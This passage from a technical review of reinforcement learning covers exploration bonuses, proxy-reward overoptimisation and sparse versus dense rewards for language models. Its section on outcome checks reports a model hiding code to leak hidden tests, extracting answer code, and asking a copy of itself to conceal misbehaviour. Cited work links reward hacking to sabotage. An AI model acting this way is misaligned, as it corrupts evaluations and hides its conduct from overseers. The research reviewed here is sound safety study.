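The same thing could happen in the version of the key-and-door example where the door is at the starting point. Suppose the agent has passed through each place on the way to the key 400 times and has reached the key 100 times. Standing beside the key earns about 0.1 per step, and walking back earns about 0.05. The unexplored space beyond the door would earn 1, but the agent has never seen it. If the counts included whether the agent was holding the key, the first step back with it would also earn 1. An agent with a first-person view is more likely to have this problem, since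 a place may look exactly the same with or without the key.

Never Give Up, a method from 2020, addresses retracing with a memory of the current episode. It multiplies two bonuses:

r_aux = r_episode · r_lifetime

The lifetime bonus is RND. The episode bonus is large when the current observation is unlike those in memory, and the method compares them using features similar to ICM's. The memory starts empty in every episode, so familiar places become rewarding again. Standing still fills the memory with near-identical observations, so the bonus soon drops.

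An agent with this bonus has little reason to stay beside the key. Unless its features indicate that it is holding the key, it also has little reason to walk back, because it passed the same places earlier in the episode. The memory therefore seems to remove an obstacle to retracing without directly rewarding it. Never Give Up thoroughly explores mazes of varying shapes and scores about 11,000 on *Montezuma's Revenge*. That score is not evidence that the agent learned to walk back, because the standard game still allows the shortcut that DQN-CTS used.

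### Chained subtasks and fatal mistakes

Some tasks require several skills in one episode. Christopher Stanton and Jeff Clune (2018) considered an agent that starts in the middle of several dead ends, each requiring a different skill, such as swimming or climbing. The agent is rewarded only after reaching the end of all of them, and nothing marks the completion of each one.

Stanton and Clune argue that lifetime exploration bonuses cause several problems. Since the bonus hardly changes during an episode, the best policy is to go to the dead end with the highest bonus and stay there. As the bonus for swimming fades over many episodes, the agent turns to climbing, but it may forget how to swim while its neural network learns to climb.

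The order of the subtasks can also trap the agent. Suppose the task requires swimming before climbing, but the agent masters climbing first. When the bonus for swimming becomes larger, the agent may learn to climb and then swim in each episode. It practises both equally often, so the bonus for climbing never overtakes the bonus for swimming, and the agent has little reason to climb again after swimming. A bonus based on the current episode would discourage the agent from staying in one dead end, though it wouldn't stop the network from forgetting. These are arguments about how the bonuses should behave, not experimental results.

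Fatal mistakes create a related problem, which Dann, Zambetta and Thangarajah (2019) call risky exploration. An agent that earns a bonus at every step loses the rest of the episode's bonuses when it dies. After a few failed attempts to jump over a skull, it may do better by waiting at a safe distance. The bonus there eventually fades and the agent retreats further, until the skull becomes interesting again and the cycle repeats. Such an agent may rarely practise the jump it needs to learn.

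### Televisions, noise and unreliable controls

Bonuses for prediction error also reward the agent for things that nobody could predict. Burda and colleagues write the general form of this bonus as −log p, where p is the probability that the agent's model gave to what happened next. Once the agent can predict an empty corridor perfectly, p is 1 and the bonus is 0. But if a television shows one of 100 pictures at random each time the agent changes the channel, even a perfect model can give each picture a probability of only 0.01. Every change of channel then earns a bonus of 4.6, however long the agent has been watching.

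They put a television like this in their nine-room maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently in long runs. ICM's features don't protect against this. Because the agent controls the channel, information about the picture helps ICM predict which action the agent took.

ICM resists noise that the agent cannot affect, but RND does not. When two groups of researchers added random pixels to the screen in *Montezuma's Revenge*, RND's score fell to nearly zero. The noise made every image new, so the agent could presumably earn the bonus without exploring.

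A television can distract an agent even when its pictures change predictably. Catacora Ocana and colleagues built one with an 8 × 8 grid of cells in 16 colours, which allows about 10⁷⁷ pictures. The agent could switch it on and off and had four other actions for changing the picture, each of which always had the same effect on a given picture. Agents trained with RND or ICM ignored the maze they were supposed to solve and kept changing the picture, almost never seeing the same one twice.

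Episodic curiosity, a method from 2019, gives the agent a bonus for observations that are many steps away from everything in its memory of the current episode. This protects it from a television that picks pictures at random, since every picture is only one step from any other. But it failed when Catacora Ocana and colleagues used a smaller television that always showed its pictures in the same order. Pictures far apart in the sequence were many steps apart, so the agent could collect bonuses by repeatedly changing the channel.

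Unreliable controls affect the agent much like a television it can never leave, because every action has an uncertain result. Catacora Ocana and colleagues tested this in a maze of seven rooms, where the agent could see only the room it was in and the only reward was for reaching a jewel in the last one. With reliable controls, an agent using ICM learned to reach the jewel in nearly every episode. When the environment repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, the agent never reached the jewel in 40,000 episodes and rarely left the first room.

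ICM handled a sparse reward and a limited view until the controls also became unreliable, which is good evidence that the difficulties interact. The researchers ran each version three times with the same settings, including a bonus weight of 0.005. Keeping the weight fixed made the comparison fair, but a different weight might have worked better with unreliable controls.

### From one hard game to another

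Much of the early evidence for bonuses came from *Montezuma's Revenge*. Taïga and colleagues (2020) used a wider range of Atari games to test three bonuses (estimated counts, ICM and RND) and a method that adds noise to the network's weights. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, summarise the result as suggesting that none of these methods did better than occasionally choosing a random action. RND clearly does better on *Montezuma's Revenge*, so the summary presumably describes the games as a whole.

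The result is consistent with Chen and colleagues' tests of EIPO, in which an ordinary RND bonus was about as likely to hurt as to help. Both averages include many games that need little exploration, so they do not show that bonuses are useless where rewards are sparse. Catacora Ocana and colleagues also take a more serious finding from Taïga's study, that success in one hard-exploration game does not predict success in another.

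The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *BYOL-Explore* (Guo et al., 2022), which reported that an agent with a curiosity bonus solved most of the Hard-Eight tasks without human demonstrations. Like ICM, the method rewards errors in predicting the features of future observations. These features come from a copy of the agent's vision network. Each update moves the copy only a small part of the way towards the current network, so the prediction target stays fairly stable while the agent's vision improves.

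A curiosity bonus can therefore work when sparse rewards, hidden state and changing layouts occur together. The result is less informative about whether the bonus can handle noise. BYOL-Explore still rewards prediction error, so a television showing random pictures would probably distract the agent too.

### Grid codes and images

A lifetime bonus can become uninformative when layouts change between episodes. If each episode begins somewhere the agent has never seen, the starting point may look as novel as anywhere else. Kayal and colleagues cite a study that found episode bonuses more important than lifetime bonuses in such environments. Another study they cite found that episode bonuses tended to do better when the layouts had little in common, and lifetime bonuses when the layouts had more in common.

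Kayal and colleagues compared bonuses on four tasks in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The agent sees only a 7 × 7 area, and in three of the tasks the layout changes between episodes. In DoorKey, for example, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and it gets a reward only for reaching the goal. The researchers trained each agent for 40 million steps and repeated each experiment five times.

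When the agent received a code for the object in each square, visit counts worked best on all four tasks. ICM also did well but learned more slowly. A simple count can therefore work with sparse rewards, a limited view and changing layouts at the same time. Counts may work here because small areas of one grid often look like areas of another, so counts from earlier layouts remain useful.

The results were very different when the agent received the same kind of view as a colour image. A version of the count bonus that groups similar images did poorly on most tasks, and ICM also performed poorly, even though the DoorKey grid was smaller for the image experiments (8 × 8 instead of 16 × 16). A bonus for varying the agent's actions, which does not depend on recognising states, did slightly better.

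Kayal and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of extracting the important features from images. Their count bonus used a 16-bit code to sort images into at most 65,536 groups, and could easily have grouped images that differed in important ways. The bonus weights may also have contributed. Kayal and colleagues took these weights, 0.005 for counts and 0.05 for ICM, from an earlier MiniGrid study and did not adjust them for images. At a weight of 0.005, reaching 200 new states earns about as much as reaching the goal quickly. A weight that suits one kind of input may be too large or too small for another, especially for ICM, whose bonus depends on the scale of its features.

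Agents that found the reward sooner did not always learn faster. On the DoorKey task with grid codes, the agent with the bonus for varied actions first reached the goal sooner than the ICM agent, but took longer to reach it a third time. A bonus can help an agent find the goal by chance without helping it learn which actions to repeat.

### Bonuses for language agents

Language models already know a lot about the world, which can discourage them from exploring. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization*, give an example from ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments. A model had to "focus on" a red light bulb and then switch it on. There was no red bulb in the room, but the model kept trying to focus on it instead of looking elsewhere.

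EMPO² adds a bonus of 1/n, where n is the number of similar states the agent has seen before. The model also writes itself tips after each attempt and uses them in some later attempts. On ScienceWorld, EMPO² averaged 75.9 out of 100, compared with 33.2 for GRPO, the algorithm it builds on. We can't attribute this difference to the bonus alone, because EMPO² also adds the tips and a new way of learning from them.

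Liu and colleagues tested the bonus separately by varying it on one task, mixing paint to make a new colour. Without the bonus, learning levelled off at a lower score. Halving the bonus's weight made learning slower but smoother, and doubling it made learning slightly unstable. The final score was similar at all three weights and with an RND bonus, so the choice of bonus and weight affected the speed and stability of learning more than the result.

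This is encouraging, but the largest weight was only four times the smallest, and the researchers tested only one task. EMPO² also averaged just 33.3 on that task, so the same remaining difficulty may have limited all the versions with a bonus.

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *What You Think Is What You See*, used curiosity to train agents that handle both images and text. Before acting, the agent writes down what it expects to happen. Their method, GLANCE, converts this prediction into visual features and compares them with features of the next image. It takes the image features from a slowly updated copy of the vision network, as BYOL-Explore does. If ŷ is the prediction and y is the result, the bonus is

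r_aux = ‖ŷ/‖ŷ‖ − y/‖y‖‖²

Dividing each feature vector by its length keeps the bonus between 0 and 4 before weighting, which limits the reward from any single surprise. A steady supply of small surprises could still distract the agent.

Li and colleagues also encountered the opposite problem, in which the bonus nearly disappeared before the agent had explored enough. This happened because the small network that converts text predictions into visual features quickly learned to match familiar images. GLANCE therefore resets this network whenever its error stops changing for a while, which makes familiar states rewarding again.

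They compared GLANCE with VAGEN, an existing training method without the bonus. In the sparse setting, the agent got no rewards for the quality of its reasoning, while in the dense setting it did. These are the average success rates:

| Task | Sparse: VAGEN | Sparse: GLANCE | Dense: VAGEN | Dense: GLANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| FrozenLake, a grid puzzle | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
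| Navigation | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Moving objects with a robot arm | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

GLANCE helped most on *Sokoban* with sparse rewards. On FrozenLake and navigation, however, it helped more with dense rewards, the opposite of what one would expect if its main benefit were finding rare rewards. Even before training, the model solved 13% of the *Sokoban* puzzles and 14% of the FrozenLake ones, so it did not have to search long for a first success.

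GLANCE also uses the prediction error to train the agent's vision network, so the error is both an auxiliary loss and an auxiliary reward. Better vision would help with either kind of reward, and could account for some of the improvement that seems, from the comparison, to come from curiosity.

### Whether any bonus works in general

No bonus has been shown to work across all these difficulties. BYOL-Explore comes closest on tasks with realistic views, and simple counts did well on a similar combination of difficulties in MiniGrid when the agent received grid codes. Neither result shows that the same method would also work with distracting televisions or unreliable controls.

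The failures do not prove that a general bonus is impossible either. Researchers found them using different learning algorithms, environments and bonus weights, so some may come from these differences rather than from the measure of novelty. Catacora Ocana and colleagues suggest testing new methods on a set of environments that each emphasise one difficulty. To find out whether a bonus still works when difficulties are combined, researchers would also need to add two or three of them at a time to the same task, and compare one fixed bonus weight with weights tuned for each version of the task.

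## Whether stronger agents exploit proxy rewards more

An agent too weak to find a rare reward will often be too weak to find a loophole as well. The hackability theorem implies that nearly every proxy reward has loopholes, but not that agents will find them. Stronger agents seem likely to find more. Researchers have tested this by strengthening agents in ways such as giving them larger networks or training them for longer, and the results depend a good deal on the method.

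### Nine proxies in four simulations

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of whether stronger agents exploit proxy rewards more. They used simulations of road traffic, an epidemic and insulin treatment for diabetes, along with the Atari game *Riverraid*. For each environment, they wrote a true reward and one or more misspecified proxies, for nine pairs in all. Some proxies gave a relevant factor too little weight. Others measured the wrong thing, and one measured traffic on only part of the road. The researchers trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward.

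Pan and colleagues made the agents more capable mainly by increasing the number of parameters in their neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In five of the nine pairs, larger networks earned less true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped sharply at a particular network size, which they call a phase transition.

One of these drops happened where cars join a motorway from a slip road. The agent controlled some of the cars, and the true objective was short journey times with little acceleration. The proxy replaced journey time with the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. If twenty cars all travelled at 25 metres per second after a merge, their average speed would be 25. If one stayed stopped on the slip road and the other nineteen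 drove at 30, the average would rise to 28.5, even though the stopped car would never finish its journey.

A designer who had studied only the small networks would have had little warning of this. Checking that the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated would not have been enough either. Pan and colleagues calculated this correlation over 30 episodes per policy and found that it was positive in most cases, including cases of reward hacking. The motorway proxy was the exception. They also tried detectors that flag an agent whose actions differ too much from those of a trusted one, but every detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one proxy.

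Two of the five failures depend on a debatable choice of true reward. In the epidemic, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as a failure only because the true reward included the political harm of acting before the public could see the danger. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the true reward was the expected cost. Pan and colleagues priced a hospital visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. At those prices, the safer treatment is more expensive only if it uses over 4,200 extra units for each visit it prevents, and some patients would still prefer it.

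Other kinds of capability had similar effects. When the cars could control their acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. More testing for infection, which gave the epidemic agent better information, lowered the true reward slightly. In *Riverraid*, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The proxy in that experiment seems to be one that had caused no trouble when the researchers varied the network's size, so a proxy that works under one kind of improvement may still cause problems under another.

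Larger networks did no harm in the four remaining pairs. One *Riverraid* proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive and penalised it for shooting, while the true reward was the game's score. Agents with larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, which score points, so both rewards rose. Some agents, however, found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued.

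### The overoptimisation curve

In language-model training, the proxy is often a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the true reward changes as a language model optimises such a proxy harder.

Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained a language model to score well on a small reward model and treated the large reward model's score as the true reward.

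To measure how far training had moved the language model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model:

KL = 𝔼_{y ∼ π}[log π(y) − log π₀(y)]

Here π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to an answer y. The divergence is zero if the two models are identical, and it grows as the trained model comes to favour answers that the starting model would rarely give. With d = √KL, the gain in true reward followed

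R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. At the peak, the slope of this curve, α − β log d − β, is zero. Solving for d gives

d* = e^(α/β − 1) and R(d*) = βd*

Past the peak, the true reward falls while the proxy score keeps rising. At e (about 2.7) times the peak distance, the true reward has fallen back to its starting value.

Small changes in β move the peak a long way. If α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.5, a KL divergence of 20, and the gain is 1.8. If β falls to 0.3, the peak moves to d = 10.3, a KL divergence of 106, and the gain rises to 3.1. In the experiments, larger reward models lowered β and left α almost unchanged. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

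Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher past the point where length helps. One remedy is to collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model as the language model changes. If α and β stay the same after each retraining, splitting the distance d into k equal stages adds βd log k to the final true reward. With β = 0.4 and d = 4.5, four stages would add about 2.5.

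Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The curve for this method is slightly different, d(α − βd), and peaks at d = α/2β. They chose this form after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. *Direct* methods, which skip the reward model and train the language model on the comparisons themselves, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve to such methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the true reward. The curve fitted well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

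All of this concerns how hard a given model optimises. Gao and colleagues also varied the size of the language model, and found that a model with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimise more than one with 1.2 billion. The larger model started with a higher true reward and gained less from training, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and true scores was almost the same.

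Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, so this is limited evidence against the rule that bigger models exploit more. Pan and colleagues' networks may have behaved differently because they were trained from scratch, so a larger one could learn policies that a smaller one couldn't, whereas both language models could presumably already write the kinds of answer that the reward model overrated. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curve may not hold for a model that can deliberately manipulate its reward model.

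### Why the true reward turns down

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the turn geometrically. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They describe a policy π by a list η of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Its return is then

J(π) = Σ η(s, a) R(s, a)

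Each reward function therefore points in a fixed direction in the space of these lists, and the lists that the agent can achieve fill a solid with flat faces. Training moves the agent in the direction of the proxy until it reaches a face. The agent then has to move along that face in a new direction, which may reduce the true reward.

Suppose a robot has ten minutes for repairs. A useful repair takes two minutes and a cosmetic one takes one. The true reward is the number of useful repairs, u, but the proxy also counts cosmetic repairs, c, so it equals u + c. If the robot starts idle, the steepest way to raise the proxy is to add both kinds equally until time runs out, at an average of 3.3 of each. After that, it can raise the proxy only by replacing each useful repair with two cosmetic ones. By the time no useful repairs remain, the proxy has risen from 6.7 to 10 and the true reward has fallen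 from 3.3 to 0.

In this example, the angle between the proxy and the true reward is 45 degrees. If a cosmetic repair earned more than half as much true reward as a useful one, the angle would be below about 18 degrees, and the true reward would keep rising after the robot ran out of time.

This leads to a rule for stopping early. The designer chooses θ, the largest angle that could plausibly separate the proxy from the true reward, and stops training at the first step where

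[J_proxy(πᵢ₊₁) − J_proxy(πᵢ)] / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin θ · ‖R_proxy‖

The left-hand side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance moved. For the robot, ‖R_proxy‖ is √2, so with θ = 45° the threshold is 1. The gain drops from 1.41 to 0.45 when the robot runs out of time, so the rule stops training at the right moment.

The rule guards against the worst true reward within the angle, so it loses reward when the true reward is less adverse. If useful repairs are really worth 3 and cosmetic ones 2, stopping when time runs out earns 16.7, while continuing would earn 20.

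Karwowski and colleagues tested their account on small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random networks of states. More optimisation eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3% of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented all of these drops, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. Karwowski and colleagues made their proxies by mixing random reward functions, so the 19.3% figure does not estimate how often real proxies fail. The guarantee disappears if the designer chooses too small an angle, and estimating η in a large environment takes a lot of computation.

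### When the outcome check is the proxy

A coding model's outcome reward often comes from automated tests. These tests are a proxy, because a model could pass them without writing software that works, just as R2D3 could open a door without stacking any blocks.

In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported how much this can matter. It was measuring the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Sol sometimes cheated. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts:

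| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Still, taking the test results at face value gives Sol a horizon more than twenty times as long as METR's standard method does. METR was only testing the finished model, so Sol presumably learned to cheat during training.

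An agent exploits a loophole only if it can find the loophole and tends to use it. In the simulations above, training pushed agents towards anything that raised the proxy, so exploitation depended almost entirely on ability. A language model's tendency to use loopholes also depends on its other training and its instructions. Suppose a strong model finds a loophole in 50% of its tasks and uses 10% of those it finds, while a weaker model finds one in 20% of its tasks and always uses it. The strong model would cheat in 5% of tasks and the weaker one in 20%.

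Some evidence suggests that a model's tendency to cheat doesn't depend only on its ability. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic software. But Transformer's news article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Sol's horizon was roughly level with that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 when cheating counted as failure. If METR tested both models with that software, they differed in how much they cheated despite having similar ability. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat.

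Developers can reduce models' tendency to exploit proxy rewards while making them more capable. In *Introducing Claude 4* (2025), Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were 65% less likely than the older, less capable Sonnet 3.7 to take shortcuts or use loopholes on tasks prone to them. This is the company's own figure, and a lower rate isn't always reassuring. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less visibly, because they may have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI had reported to METR included attempts by Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

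Learning to cheat on tests may also lead a model to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks with known loopholes. As it learned to cheat, it also became more willing to sabotage code and cooperate with malicious users, although the training had not rewarded either. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the other misbehaviour largely disappeared. They chose tasks they knew the model could exploit, so the study is evidence that cheating can lead to other misbehaviour, but not of how often this happens in ordinary training.

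### What a proof of catastrophe assumes

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers the extreme case of an agent that knows its environment fully and perfectly maximises a fixed proxy. The proxy depends only on outcomes. For example, a designer might reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. A result counts as catastrophic if its expected value falls below a threshold V, which lies between the value of acting without any information and the lower value of skilfully pursuing an unrelated goal. These two baselines are much like those in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*.

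They prove that to keep such an agent above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least

(1/p) · [V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))]

bits of information about the true reward. Here b is the lower baseline plus half its standard deviation. The probability p is the best chance that a capable agent has, averaged over environments, of bringing about any one particular outcome. The factor 1/p appears because a good outcome may turn out to be unattainable, so the proxy has to identify many alternatives.

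With V = 0.5 and b = 0.01, the expression in brackets is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. The paper's own illustration gives millions or billions of terabytes because it assumes that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes. But the bound depends on the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, which is small unless safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

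The proof also assumes that the true reward of one outcome is independent of the true reward of any other, so knowing that people hate one blackout would not help the agent predict that they would hate the next. A second version of the theorem allows similar outcomes to share the same reward, but the rewards of different groups are still independent. Human preferences are surely more regular than this, so a proxy could probably convey much more with the same number of bits. Both versions also assume that whether an outcome is good is independent of whether the agent can attain it.

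Marklund and colleagues say that their results apply to any objective that current industrial methods produce. But they acknowledge that a deployed model with fixed parameters is not explicitly maximising an objective, and they leave both such models and objectives that designers keep updating to future work. The theorem is therefore a reason to worry about perfect optimisation of a fixed goal, but it does not predict what a system like GPT-5.6 Sol will do.

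The paper also proves that weak optimisation can be useful. For any limit on the number of bits, however small, optimising some proxy within that limit beats acting without information, provided the agent optimises gently enough and the uninformed policies are not all equally good. This resembles the early part of Gao and colleagues' curve, where the true reward is still rising.

### How much optimisation a proxy can support

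How gentle the optimisation needs to be depends on how much the proxy has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a simple model of this, in which the true reward of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a designer has M comparisons and lets the policy move a KL divergence of at most K from the starting model, the expected gain in true reward is at most

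σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2qM)})

where q is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2qM), more optimisation cannot raise this limit, and only more data can. Data raises it very slowly. With q = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by about 37%.

Their experiments followed Gao and colleagues' design with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. For each amount of data M, they found the highest true reward that best-of-n sampling could reach with up to 8,192 answers. With the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to √log M, plus a constant, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so this test barely distinguishes the two. Curves based on √M and M explained only 80% and 57%. The pattern also held when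 the researchers reweighted answers by their proxy scores, which approximates reinforcement learning. They did not train a policy or use human labels.

The evidence is therefore strongest that optimisation pressure makes exploitation worse. As an agent is optimised harder against a fixed, imperfect proxy, gains in the true reward shrink and often turn into losses, though in many of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments the true reward never fell. Greater capability is most clearly dangerous when it lets an agent do something new, such as control a car more precisely or find a hidden test. Size alone is a poor guide, because a larger model may optimise no harder than a smaller one, or may be less likely to cheat. A better proxy delays the losses, but if a designer improves it only by collecting more comparisons, each further improvement will need far more data. A proxy that was safe for one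 agent is also untested for a new one that has more tools, was trained for longer or behaves differently.

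## What language-model training shows about sparse and dense rewards

When a problem is so hard that a language model gets every answer wrong, the model has no reward to learn from, and training stalls as it did for DQN on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The developer can keep the outcome reward, which depends only on the final result, or add process rewards for intermediate steps.

### Learning from groups of answers

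Many developers train language models with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each question, the model writes a group of G answers, and a checker gives each answer i a reward rᵢ. The answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G)/G

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The original GRPO also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but a variant called Dr. GRPO does not.

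Suppose one of eight answers to a question is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.125, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.875 and each wrong one −0.125. If all eight are wrong or all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

A model that gets a question right 0.1% of the time will produce a correct answer in only about 0.8% of its groups of eight (1 − 0.999⁸). With 64 answers per group the share rises to 6.2%, but each group takes eight times as much computing, so finding each correct answer takes no less computing than before. If the model is right half the time, 99% of groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers.

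Long tasks easily lead to success rates this low. If an agent gets each step right 80% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes 26% of six-step tasks, 4.4% of 14-step tasks and 0.12% of 30-step tasks.

### A task the model never solves

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied a model with a zero success rate at finding paths through a star-shaped graph. The graph had ten branches leading out from the centre, and each path was ten nodes long. The model received a list of connections and had to write out the path from the centre to a given endpoint. The task required no outside knowledge, and the researchers could make it easier by shrinking the graph.

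A model that could follow any branch to its end without error would pick the right branch by chance one time in ten. The trained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never produced a correct path, so it presumably made mistakes while following branches.

They tried Dr. GRPO and three methods that should cope better with rare rewards:

- VinePPO improves credit assignment. From the points just before and just after each step, the model finishes the answer several times, and the step gets credit for any change in the success rate.
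- Rewarding Progress adds a step reward calculated in the same way, except that a different policy, called the prover, finishes the answers.
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rewards the model for getting at least one of N answers right, which should encourage it to vary its answers.

All four methods finished with a success rate of zero, but they succeeded on a much smaller graph, with three branches and three-node paths, which the model could already solve about 20% of the time.

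VinePPO's step rewards turned out not to be dense at all. The credit for a step is

A(step) = V(after) − V(before)

where V is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. If every continuation fails, both values are zero, and so is the credit. This closely resembles potential-based shaping with the model's own success rate as the potential, and a potential of zero everywhere adds nothing. Training VinePPO and Rewarding Progress for about five times as long made no difference.

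Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning gives failed answers a very large weight when nearly every answer fails. This pushes the model away from what it wrote but gives it no information about what to write instead. On a medium-sized graph, the model began repeating the same characters. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented this, but the success rate stayed at zero.

Prakash and Buvanesh succeeded by changing the training questions. They kept Dr. GRPO and its outcome reward but took half of the questions from graphs with five branches and five-node paths. The model then learned the hard task as well.

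Some easier questions did not help. With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to check two branches and then answer, which does not work when there are ten. With five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly in the list of connections. In both cases the average reward levelled off at about 0.5, because the model solved only the easy half of the questions. A mixture of all four sizes worked, so a designer may not need to know in advance which easier questions will help, but the model must be able to solve some of them at the start.

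### Dense rewards based on the answer

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They argue that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach a model behaviour it almost never produces by itself.

In their first task, the model had to produce a 68-character film quotation about a box of chocolates. The sparse reward was for including the exact quotation, with a deduction for extra text. The dense reward was

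r = max(0, 1 − D/n)

where D is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's text into the quotation, and n is the length of the longer of the two.

The second task was a competition problem about how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The solutions lie on two lines, with 51 on one and 67 on the other. Both lines pass through the origin, so the answer is 117, and a model that counts the origin twice gets 118.

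The sparse reward was 1 for answering 117 and 0 otherwise. For the dense reward, a larger language model checked each solution for five milestones, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. The later milestones were worth more so that the model being trained would not learn to reach only the early ones. An answer of 117 earned 1, and an answer of 118 earned 0.6.

The researchers also fine-tuned some models to make the right answer more likely before reinforcement learning, and others to suppress it. These are the success rates, in percent, for the unmodified models and one suppressed model:

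| Task | Model | Before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Quotation | Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.71 | 7.0 |
| Quotation | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 | 10.0 | 48.8 |
| Quotation | Qwen2-7B | 3.52 | 99.9 | Over 98 |
| Competition problem | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.92 | 10.2 | 92.2 |
| Competition problem | The same model, suppressed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

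The largest difference is on the competition problem, where the dense reward raised the success rate to 92% and the sparse reward raised it only to 10%. A longer run might have narrowed this gap, because the sparse reward still provided some information. At the starting success rate of 3.9%, about 27% of groups of eight answers would contain a correct one. Qwen2-7B started at a similar rate on the quotation and learned it fully from the sparse reward, after about 40 training steps without progress.

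After fine-tuning that made it produce the quotation 14% of the time, Qwen3-1.7B reached 98.7% with the sparse reward but did worse with the dense edit-distance reward. Clay and colleagues think this is because the dense reward doesn't favour an exact match enough over a close one. If the model adds an apostrophe that the target lacks, for example, its dense reward falls only from 1 to 0.986, while its sparse reward falls to 0.

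### Whether the source of the reward explains the difference

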